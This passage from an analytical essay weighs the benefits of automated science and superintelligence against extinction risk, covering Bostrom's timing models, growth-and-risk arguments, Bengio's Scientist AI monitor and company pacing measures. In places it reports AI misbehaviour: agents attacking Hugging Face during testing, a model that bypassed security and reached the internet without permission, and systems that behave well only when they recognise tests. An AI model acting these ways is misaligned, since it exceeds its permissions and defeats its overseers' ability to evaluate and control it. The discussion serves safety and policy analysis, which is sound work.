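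These are reasonable grounds for lowering the specialists' figures somewhat, but not for dividing them by 140. Guessing what other forecasters will say takes a different skill from judging what someone could do with a virus. All the forecasts were also made before AI models could answer practical virology questions better than virologists do, so even the specialists may have underestimated the danger.

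Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being right. If the specialists are right, he sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so that pausing would be too late. If it is not too late, he sees a 50% chance that faster science would make people safer by producing defences sooner. That leaves 25% × 50% × 50%, or about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

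Clancy concludes that faster science is very probably good, and that funders should speed up science and reduce its dangers as two separate projects, without worrying much about how they interact. He doesn't multiply the 6% by the size of the possible loss, because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. But the loss would be vast, so the 6% is not reassuring on its own. The same numbers also give a 6% chance that the danger is large and faster science reduces it. For someone who cares mainly about the distant future, whether faster science is good depends on which of those two effects is bigger, which Clancy's model doesn't estimate.

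### How much the distant future counts

Clancy gives future people the same moral weight as people alive today, but he discounts the benefits of science by 2% a year because he assumes a 2% chance each year that the world will change too much for past trends to help predict the future. He does not try to predict the effects of science after such a change. A benefit 100 years away therefore counts for 13% as much as the same benefit today.

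That rate doesn't determine how much value extinction would destroy, because Clancy leaves open the value of everything after such a change. To make the thresholds easier to judge, he calculated which discount rates would produce them if the population stayed constant and incomes grew by 1% a year. The lowest threshold is 95 years under the specialists' forecasts, equivalent to a rate of 1.4%, and 19,000 years under the superforecasters' forecasts, equivalent to about 0.05%. The lowest rate in the American government guidance that Clancy cites was 1.1%. At that rate, a pause would be the better choice under the specialists' forecasts and his more realistic assumptions about health, but not under the superforecasters' forecasts.

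Critics object that any constant discount rate of this size leads to absurd conclusions over long periods. At 1% a year, a civilisation 10,000 years from now counts for less than one meal today. The same reasoning would have justified people in the Stone Age in sacrificing all later generations for a small benefit to themselves.

Defenders of the discount rate reply that it reflects ignorance about the distant future, not indifference to it. Nobody in the Stone Age could have known how their choices would affect the present, and people today know little about the year 12,000. If humanity also faces a constant chance of dying out from other causes, a constant discount rate follows.

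The reply works well for the benefits of science, which become harder to predict over time, but badly for extinction, which is one of the few events with a predictable effect on the distant future, because no people will be alive then. The right discount rate is also unknown, and that uncertainty lowers the effective rate for distant years. If the right rate is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%, the average weight on a year five centuries away is about 0.30, almost all of it from the lower rate. This is the same as discounting by 0.24% a year.

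Another common reason for discounting doesn't apply to extinction. Economists count future money for less because future people will probably be richer and need it less. But extinction takes away lives, and a person's life is not worth less because they are rich.

With a very low rate, the thresholds become easy to reach. If humanity spread into space and grew to 100 times its present population, it would pass the later version's highest threshold, 91,000 years of present welfare, in less than a thousand years. But that calculation counts the lives of people who would otherwise never exist as a benefit, which many philosophers reject.

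### What automation would change

Clancy's model is about science in general. He told 80,000 Hours that he left out the dangers of AI partly because academic science is not the main driver of AI progress. Transformative AI appears in the model only as something that may end the period he can predict. It accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the 2% yearly chance that this period ends, and his main calculations assume that pausing science would not change that figure. Automating science would change it, because systems that can do research can also do research on AI. The model therefore can't be used to judge automated science, but parts of it are still useful.

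Clancy's optimism rests partly on his view that a pause may come too late, because the knowledge needed for an engineered pandemic may already be in print and people may lack only the AI to help them use it. That is a reason not to slow down ordinary biology, but it would be a warning against building AI that can read the whole literature and design experiments, because such AI would make that knowledge usable.

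Automation would also worsen the timing. In the later version of the model, a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to spread around the world, so its benefits take 74 years to reach the average person. If automation made research ten times faster, the 20 years would shrink to two, but poverty and weak health systems would still slow the spread, so the benefits would take about 56 years. Dangers that Clancy expected after 15 years could arrive in 18 months, and a new virus can spread within weeks.

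On the other hand, automation might end the time of perils sooner. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that it may be best to speed up growth to get through it quickly. At the specialists' extinction risk of 0.023% a year, 50 years of peril add up to a risk of about 1.1%, and five years to about 0.1%. But shortening the period reduces the risk only if the risk depends on how long the period lasts. If each dangerous discovery carries its own risk, making the same discoveries in five years instead of 50 doesn't reduce the total risk, and it leaves less time to prepare for each one.

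The AI that automates science could also cause a catastrophe itself, which is the risk in Jones's model. A rough calculation combines the two models. If one extra year of science is worth one to eight weeks of the world's present welfare, bringing a century of science forward would be worth about two to 15 years of that welfare, ignoring diminishing returns. Someone who values humanity's future at 100 years of present welfare could then accept a one-time extinction risk of 2% to 15%, a range that includes Jones's 4.9%. Someone who values the future at 10,000 years of present welfare could accept no more than about 0.15%.

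## Whether to proceed now, later or never

Jones's models leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer before going ahead. A delay would give researchers time to reduce the danger, but meanwhile people would die of diseases that automated research might have cured. How long a society should wait depends largely on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who already exist, or will exist whatever is decided, count. On the impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people count too. Nick Bostrom has written about the timing of technology from both points of view, in papers 23 years apart.

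### Why safety comes first on the impersonal view

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay loses only a tiny part of it. The loss from delay is still large, since stars are burning up energy that could support vast numbers of people if humanity settled space. By Bostrom's more cautious estimate, each second of delay loses about 100 trillion possible lives.

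If humanity could flourish for a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of that time, which is as bad as a 1% chance of losing all of it. Bostrom therefore judged that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-century delay would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only one in ten million.

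The argument assumes that future lives would be good and that failing to create them is a real loss. Bostrom noted in the same paper that someone who counts only existing people would reach a different conclusion. That person would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before the benefits arrive.

### A risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that balance. The paper is about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), not automated science in general. But the main benefit he expects from superintelligence is automated medicine, which would cure diseases and reverse ageing.

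Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. The patient may die on the operating table, but will certainly die without the operation. Likewise, people are already dying in a world without superintelligence, about 170,000 a day or 62 million a year.

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left, roughly the gap between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, they might live another 1,400 years on average. That is how long people would last if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

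(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

That result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years, which assumes AI systems that nobody has built. If AI medicine gave people only 20 extra years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit on x would drop to one in three.

The formula also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that only billionaires might get it. If one person in a hundred got it, average life expectancy would be about 54 years and the limit would be 25%, but the other 99 would face the risk without benefiting.

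### How long to wait for safety research

In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and people choose when to launch. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

- P is the risk of catastrophe at which people should launch.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
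- m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- r is the speed at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
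| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk hardly falls, people die of old age during the wait and the launch becomes almost no safer. If it falls very fast, a year or two of waiting is enough to make the launch fairly safe. The longest waits make sense when the risk falls quickly enough to be worth waiting for but takes years to become low.

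However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, but the actual rate is about 0.76% (62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people), because most people are fairly young and will die later. With 0.76% in the formula and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should launch when the risk reaches about 6% instead of 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, even someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore wait roughly ten years instead of eight months.

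Discounting also makes people more willing to wait, because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life far more than the value of the next few decades. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best time to wait rises from zero to 29 years. Discounting has the opposite effect if life after the launch would be much better than life today, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

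In a fuller version, Bostrom keeps the 3% discount rate, assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, and gives each additional year less value the longer a person lives. On these assumptions, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people should wait about eight years, when the launch would still have a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

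Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after AI developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their research. He suggests the risk might fall at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the following year, and much more slowly after that.

If safety research speeds up once an AI system exists, Bostrom advises building the system quickly and pausing before launch, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety research lowers it by only 5% a year until the system exists. People who cannot change the arrival date should pause for about nine months once the system is ready. If they could build it immediately, they should do so and then pause for 16 months, which would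 bring the launch forward by about four and a half years.

The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, and Bostrom chose those rates to illustrate the idea. He also assumes that the danger from the system itself comes at launch. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so a powerful system can do harm while researchers are studying it. If systems are also dangerous during testing, building them early is less attractive.

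In Bostrom's model with safety tests, developers launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than launching on a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years. Bostrom assumes that a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 10% of its tests, but a system that recognises tests and behaves well during them would pass far more often than that assumption implies.

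Better medicine could make waiting less harmful. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, Bostrom calculates, a 50-year delay would harm them less than a ten-year delay at today's death rates. Narrower AI tools might produce some of that improvement without superintelligence. Several readers complained that he never estimates how likely this is, although it could change his conclusion more than most of the quantities he varies. He gives it little weight because new treatments need long trials and then take time to spread. That is true, but a launch several decades away would leave time for both.

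Older, sicker and poorer people have more to gain from an early launch, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. Bostrom argues that the best launch date is therefore earlier if policy gives extra weight to the worst off. He does not endorse any particular policy, and he warns that a badly designed pause could push research into less careful countries or become a permanent ban.

### The people his model leaves out

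Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, objected to using the person-affecting view. He argued that any earlier generation following it would have had to stake humanity's whole future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not think the view is correct all things considered, but sees it as one component of a more plausible position. He also thinks governments behave more as if they served existing citizens than everyone who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. He is right about that difference, which has a large effect on the numbers.

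Another participant in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to benefit future generations. With an extinction risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay before launch rose from eight months to 11 years. These people would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

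Bostrom left a full impersonal analysis for later work, but a rough version is possible with the same method. The impersonal view is concerned with whether humanity survives, so the harm from waiting depends on the yearly risk of extinction from other causes rather than the death rate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites estimates from *The Precipice* of the chance of an existential catastrophe this century: 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen dangers created by people, and 1 in 50 from other dangers created by people. Together, these come to about 0.09% a year.

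If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people should launch a superintelligence after about 30 years, when the risk has dropped to just under 1%. Launching earlier might protect humanity from other dangers, but those dangers add less than three percentage points of risk in that time, while safety research removes 19. This result depends on research continuing to make AI safer at that rate, because with no progress, waiting would only add risk.

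### What living people want

Existing people also care about more than how long they live. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that they want happy lives for their children, do not want the world to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed, but replied that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, and that AI could help people understand the world better. He conceded that a wish for humanity to survive belongs to the analysis he had set aside.

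In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that people would recognise their own preferences in these models. He imagines asking an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most people to find the question absurd rather than name even 1%. That is a guess, and the evidence on what people think about extinction is mixed. One of Habryka's opponents cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

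Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. His fuller models allow for this by giving later years less value, using a figure from health economics. But someone with those preferences and no discount rate would refuse the coin flip and still accept a 93% risk of death for a chance to live 1,400 years instead of 40. Researchers estimated such preferences from choices about ordinary lifespans, so the estimates are a weak guide to choices about living 1,400 years.

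### Who agreed to the operation

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery. A patient can refuse surgery, but a company that launched superintelligence would impose its risks on everyone. Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Kulveit similarly objects that Bostrom leaves the decision about surgery to a planner who adds up everyone's life-years.

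Bostrom replied to Kulveit that analyzing the trade-offs of a treatment can inform a patient's choice without taking it away, and that the same is true of AI, whoever ought to decide. He also expects the actual decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. His reply adequately defends doing the analysis, but it doesn't give a company the right to act on the result.

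A majority vote to proceed could expose billions of people who voted no to a risk of death, and a majority vote to wait would bind dying patients who would rather take that risk. Even so, most people accept that a risk to everyone should require wider agreement than a risk someone takes alone.

Häggström also calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because he thinks it lets Bostrom publish striking arguments for speed and then disown them as mere consequences of an assumption. Bostrom states the restriction clearly in both the subtitle and the text. But he drops it when he writes that surgery is the appropriate comparison for superintelligence, and he admitted to Kulveit that people might well misuse the paper in this way.

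The 97% figure is the most open to misuse. A footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allows x to stand for the share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone does. One reader concluded that the paper's simple rule would also approve of killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, but for someone who cares even slightly about future generations, it is better than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children.

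Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. He agreed that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. The exact number matters little in his models with discounting. At 3% a year, a lifespan of a billion years would raise the limit only from 44% to 45%.

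### Whether going faster could be safer

Bostrom treats delay as a way to improve safety, but Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that slowing technology down can make extinction more likely. In the original 2020 version of the argument, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be living through a time of perils because it is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assume that each level of technology carries a yearly risk of catastrophe. If technology moves twice as fast along the same path, people spend half as long at each level, so the total risk halves. Stopping is the worst choice, because people would face the present level's risk forever. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and the chance would keep falling towards zero after that.

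Speed helps in this way only if safer levels lie ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect wealth to make later levels safer, because rich people need extra consumption less and have more to lose. In their model, the yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of giving up for safety. If α is 1 and β is 2, and technology doubles while consumption stays at its old level, x halves and the risk becomes 2 × ¼, or half of what it was. A poor society might prefer to consume more and let the risk rise, while a richer one would choose safety, so the risk would rise and then fall as society grew richer.

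The argument fails if some safety measures do not speed up along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger grows with technology, while safety measures improve only as time passes, dividing the danger by (1 + t)² after t years. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If people speed it up to (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Automated science could easily create this imbalance, because AI can speed up virus design much more than vaccine trials or treaties.

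Faster research also doesn't reduce the total risk if the danger comes from the experiments themselves, and rushing could make each experiment more dangerous. If doing research ten times as fast multiplies the yearly risk by a hundred, then making the same discoveries in a tenth of the time carries ten times the total risk.

The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good reason not to halt technology as a whole. It doesn't show that a tenfold acceleration by AI would be safe, since that could be well above the safest rate. It also doesn't count against delaying one dangerous technology while others go ahead. The paper notes that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may reduce the danger more than changing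 the speed of all research.

Their argument also relies on people using their wealth sensibly. In a comment quoted in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, objected that the original version treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. But states and companies compete. A country can be rich enough to want much more safety and still build a dangerous system because it fears a rival will build one first.

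## Options between full pursuit and refusal

A society may want new medicines but fear AI scientists it cannot control. It can then limit what these systems do, which fields they work in, or how quickly companies improve them. Each limit gives up some benefit to reduce risk, and each can fail in a different way.

### Tools that leave research to people

Mohammad Hosseini, who works on preventive medicine at Northwestern University, argued in a 2026 opinion article for Newsday that science doesn't need autonomous AI. He wants "AI in the loop", where people do the research and AI checks and strengthens it. In the more usual arrangement, with humans in the loop, machines do the research and people verify the output. Hosseini objects that this makes scientists an add-on.

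AlphaFold, which Hosseini calls a turning point for AI in science, shows how much a narrow tool can do. Given the sequence of amino acids in a protein, it predicts the protein's shape and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. A biologist still chooses the protein and interprets the shape. Google DeepMind has used AlphaFold to predict more than 200 million structures, and two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

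But AlphaFold had unusually good data. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratory scientists had worked out over five decades and put in a public database. Few scientific problems have a dataset like that. For a poorly understood disease, somebody first has to decide what to measure, and a narrow tool can't do that.

Hosseini answers the arguments that autonomy would speed up medicine, save money and help with climate change. He says science improves health only when it follows human values, which people dispute and cannot easily turn into algorithms. He adds that estimates of the savings often leave out the costs of developing the AI, supervising it and redoing faulty work, and that people already know enough about climate change to act. He also doubts that safeguards would solve the problem, citing a Financial Times investigation in which freely available software bypassed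 some models' protections in under ten minutes.

He is largely right about climate change, but his reply on medicine is weak. Hardly anyone disputes that a drug for Alzheimer's disease would be good, so disagreement about values gives little reason to find one more slowly. He also doesn't estimate how much discovery a tools-only policy would prevent or delay. The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea. If people keep doing 30% of the work at today's speed, research can become at most 3.3 times faster. That rules out a century of progress in a decade, though tripling the speed of science would still be a major achievement.

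Tools remove most of the risk of losing control, because people decide on each step. They do much less to prevent misuse, which can happen without any autonomy. In 2022, researchers at a small drug company reported that their molecule-design software, which normally avoids toxic compounds, had proposed 40,000 potentially lethal ones in under six hours when they set it to favor toxicity.

### Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI

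Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants to build an AI system that is far more capable than AlphaFold but still has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues described the design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would explain the world and answer questions, and people would decide what to do with the answers. Despite its name, this makes it close to the opposite of an autonomous AI scientist.

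The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, if the theory is true)

For example, someone might ask whether a new drug will damage the liver. One theory of how the body breaks down the drug has a probability of 70% and implies a 2% chance of damage. A rival theory has a probability of 30% and implies a 40% chance. The overall chance of damage is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or 13.4%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 2%. Scientist AI could also estimate which experiment would best distinguish between the two theories, and people could then run that experiment.

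Bengio and colleagues think this design is safer because of how they would train it. Today's agents learn to imitate people, please them or earn a score, and any of these can teach a model to pursue something its developers didn't intend. The proposed system would instead learn to answer questions about probability, which have one right answer for a given set of data and starting assumptions, so training leaves less room for a hidden aim. That argument is strongest for a perfectly trained system, but real training only approximates the right answer, and nobody knows what a large approximate model might learn.

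Scientist AI could also supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. This would help most against a single dangerous act. If an agent took 1,000 steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, every step would pass a 1% limit, but the chance of at least one causing serious harm would be 63%. The system would therefore have to judge whole plans as well as single steps.

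In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). In July 2026, LawZero published a formal safety case, or structured argument for safety, for a goal-free AI that monitors other models and blocks them when necessary (Digital Journal, *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI*, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million dollars (Fortin, *ALL IN 2026*, 2026). The money makes a serious attempt possible, but it is much less than the leading AI companies spend, and a safety case doesn't show that the system will be good at science.

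One main objection to Scientist AI is that agents will beat tools in the market, as the writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent acts without waiting for a person, and it learns better because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. If he is right, companies and countries that restrict themselves to Scientist AI will fall behind those that don't.

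The other objection is that anyone with access to Scientist AI could turn it into an agent. A short program could ask it which next step would most probably achieve some goal, carry out the step, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger. Developers could block such chains of questions, but only while they control who runs the system. If its weights became public, someone could build a dangerous agent around it, even if it was safe on its own.

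### Protective discoveries first

Under differential technology development, funders and governments try to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished three kinds of technology worth speeding up: those that make a dangerous technology safer to use, those that defend against it, and those that provide the same benefit with less risk, such as wind power in place of coal.

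Automation makes the order of discoveries more important, because it doesn't speed up everything equally. Suppose a method of making dangerous viruses is ten years of research away. A defence needs 11 years of research and three more for testing and manufacture, so it arrives four years after the method. If AI makes research ten times faster but doesn't speed up testing and manufacture, the method arrives after one year and the defence after 4.1, leaving people unprotected for about three years. If funders instead delay the dangerous work so that it finishes when the defence is ready, there is no unprotected period, and the work still finishes almost six years earlier than it would have without AI.

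Delaying only a few lines of work keeps most of the benefits of automated science, but this option fails when nobody can tell which lines are protective. The virologists who ran the H5N1 experiments said they were helping the world prepare for a natural pandemic. Microsoft's researchers had to use AI to redesign dangerous proteins before they could improve the screening of DNA orders.

One practical test is whether a technology would still protect people if attackers knew everything about it. Air filters and sewage monitoring for new viruses pass. A list of mutations that help a virus spread fails, whatever its purpose. The test works less well for basic research, because nobody studying the defences of bacteria in the 1980s could have known that it would lead to gene editing. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty in 1980, writing that a technology's effects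 are hard to predict while it is new and easy to change, and that it is hard to change by the time they are clear. Funders can therefore rank engineering projects close to completion much more reliably than open-ended research.

### Limits by field and by stage

A government could also allow different levels of autonomy in different fields. On King's scale, it might permit level 4 in mathematics, where a system runs a whole research programme, and restrict virology to level 2, where people approve the important steps. Mathematics is a sensible place to start because a computer can check the results and errors carry no risk of infection. Materials science could come next, with limits on explosives and poisons. Work on pathogens would come last.

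This order would keep many of the early gains, because AI is already best at mathematics. It would give up some of the most valuable medical research, at least at first, though much of medicine involves no dangerous germs.

Limiting AI to certain fields of science is difficult because progress in one field can create risks in another. AI models have found weaknesses in the encryption that people rely on, though mathematics had seemed a harmless field. Companies also train general models, so a system that improves at mathematics may improve at biology too, even if the law bars it from working on biology. The limits would have to apply to things a government can control, such as research grants, access to robotic laboratories and orders for DNA.

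Requiring human approval at set points would limit an AI agent's autonomy within a project. The agent might need permission before it runs a physical experiment, buys a restricted material, scales up a process or publishes a method. This protects against irreversible actions as long as the reviewers understand what they are approving. But it becomes more burdensome as AI gets faster. If a project involves 90 days of work and five approvals of two days each, waiting takes up 10% of the total time. If AI cuts the work to five days, waiting takes up two thirds. Laboratories would then press for fewer or quicker reviews, and a committee that used to read 20 proposals a year might receive hundreds.

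Biologists faced a similar problem in 1974, when they paused work on combining DNA at the request of the American biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues. In February 1975, scientists at the Asilomar conference replaced the pause with a graded system. They matched safety measures to the estimated danger of each experiment, required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and advised against the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe.

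The biologists' restraint did little harm. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. Starting with strict rules and loosening them as evidence comes in would also suit automated laboratories. But the biologists paused before anyone had a business to protect. Genentech, often considered the first company built on the new methods, was founded in 1976. AI companies, by contrast, already have investors, customers and close rivals.

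### What the influenza pause achieved

The H5N1 dispute led to a harder test of restraint. In January 2012, the virologists involved announced a voluntary 60-day pause in their research, which they extended to about a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading between mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily.

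The pause affected about 20 projects, and the NIH later exempted roughly half of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for proposals of this kind. By 2019, officials had approved two H5N1 projects. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another suspension of funding for dangerous research on pathogens.

A funding pause is easy to enforce, because the government only has to stop paying. This one gave officials three years to write rules, but it didn't settle whether the experiments were worth their risk, and it didn't bind private laboratories or other countries. A similar pause could stop universities and national laboratories from giving AI agents control of experiments on pathogens. It would hardly affect the leading AI companies, which pay for their own research.

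### Slowing the leading companies

Pacing means slowing the development of AI without stopping it. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for the ability to slow development. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz), OpenAI replied that the world might need to slow AI down "at some point in the future". By September, OpenAI had paused the training of its most powerful models because one of them had bypassed security measures and accessed the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

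Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November and said that no incident had prompted it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would start pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in January, at least six weeks late. It wanted the time to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

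The measure most relevant to automated science is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading companies to wait 60 to 90 days at first. The wait is meant to prevent the extreme case of the feedback loop, in which each AI system builds the next without human understanding. It would give people time to examine each new model before it is used to develop its successor, while patients, mathematicians and other scientists could still use it.

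Members of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, put the gain from the six-week training delay at a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The waiting periods would gain more time than this if companies kept to them throughout the acceleration. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

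| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The gains are small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A simple formula makes the point:

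time lost = length of wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

If a new model would make research 6% faster, going without it for six weeks would delay research by about 2.4 days (42 × (1 − 1/1.06)). If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would cause a delay of 30 days per model, or 120 days over four models. Waiting periods therefore delay research more as AI takes over more of it. If Google was right in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its overall progress, a waiting period would delay research very little today.

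All the estimates in the table come from one group's model of how AI will speed up its own development, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland describes his as highly uncertain. In September, Amodei expressed the hope, quoted by Gould and Bostock, that pacing could greatly reduce the danger if it gained "even an extra year or two". The estimates still count against that hope, because they put the gain from a 60-day wait at about four months.

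But the six-week delay was meant mainly to improve security, not to gain time. If someone steals a model's weights, later restraint by its developer achieves little, so better security could matter far more than the two or three days gained. The benefit depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks, and outsiders can see little of that. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might be busy with later stages of training, in which case the delay would not slow it down. Another replied that if such a public promise were false, someone would probably blow the whistle.

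OpenAI's proposal came out the same day. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

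OpenAI suggests tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in research ability if one has more training on long tasks or better tools. OpenAI would also set the first limit at the point where people can no longer follow a model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models are already becoming harder to monitor, so the first limit may be close.

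In September, OpenAI wrote that its reasons for automating research do not mean that rapid self-improvement is "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It still plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a researcher, if put to work on better AI, would be the main ingredient of rapid self-improvement, so the company is relying on its ability to stop partway.

Voluntary pacing has a deeper weakness, which Amodei partly admits. He wants Anthropic to set an example that other companies follow, and an example is more influential when the leader sets it. But staying in the lead also pushes rivals to go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor trade-off because even Anthropic's best practices are far from good enough for superintelligence. A law would reduce the conflict within one country, since no company would fall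 behind a domestic rival by obeying it.

### A ban on superintelligence

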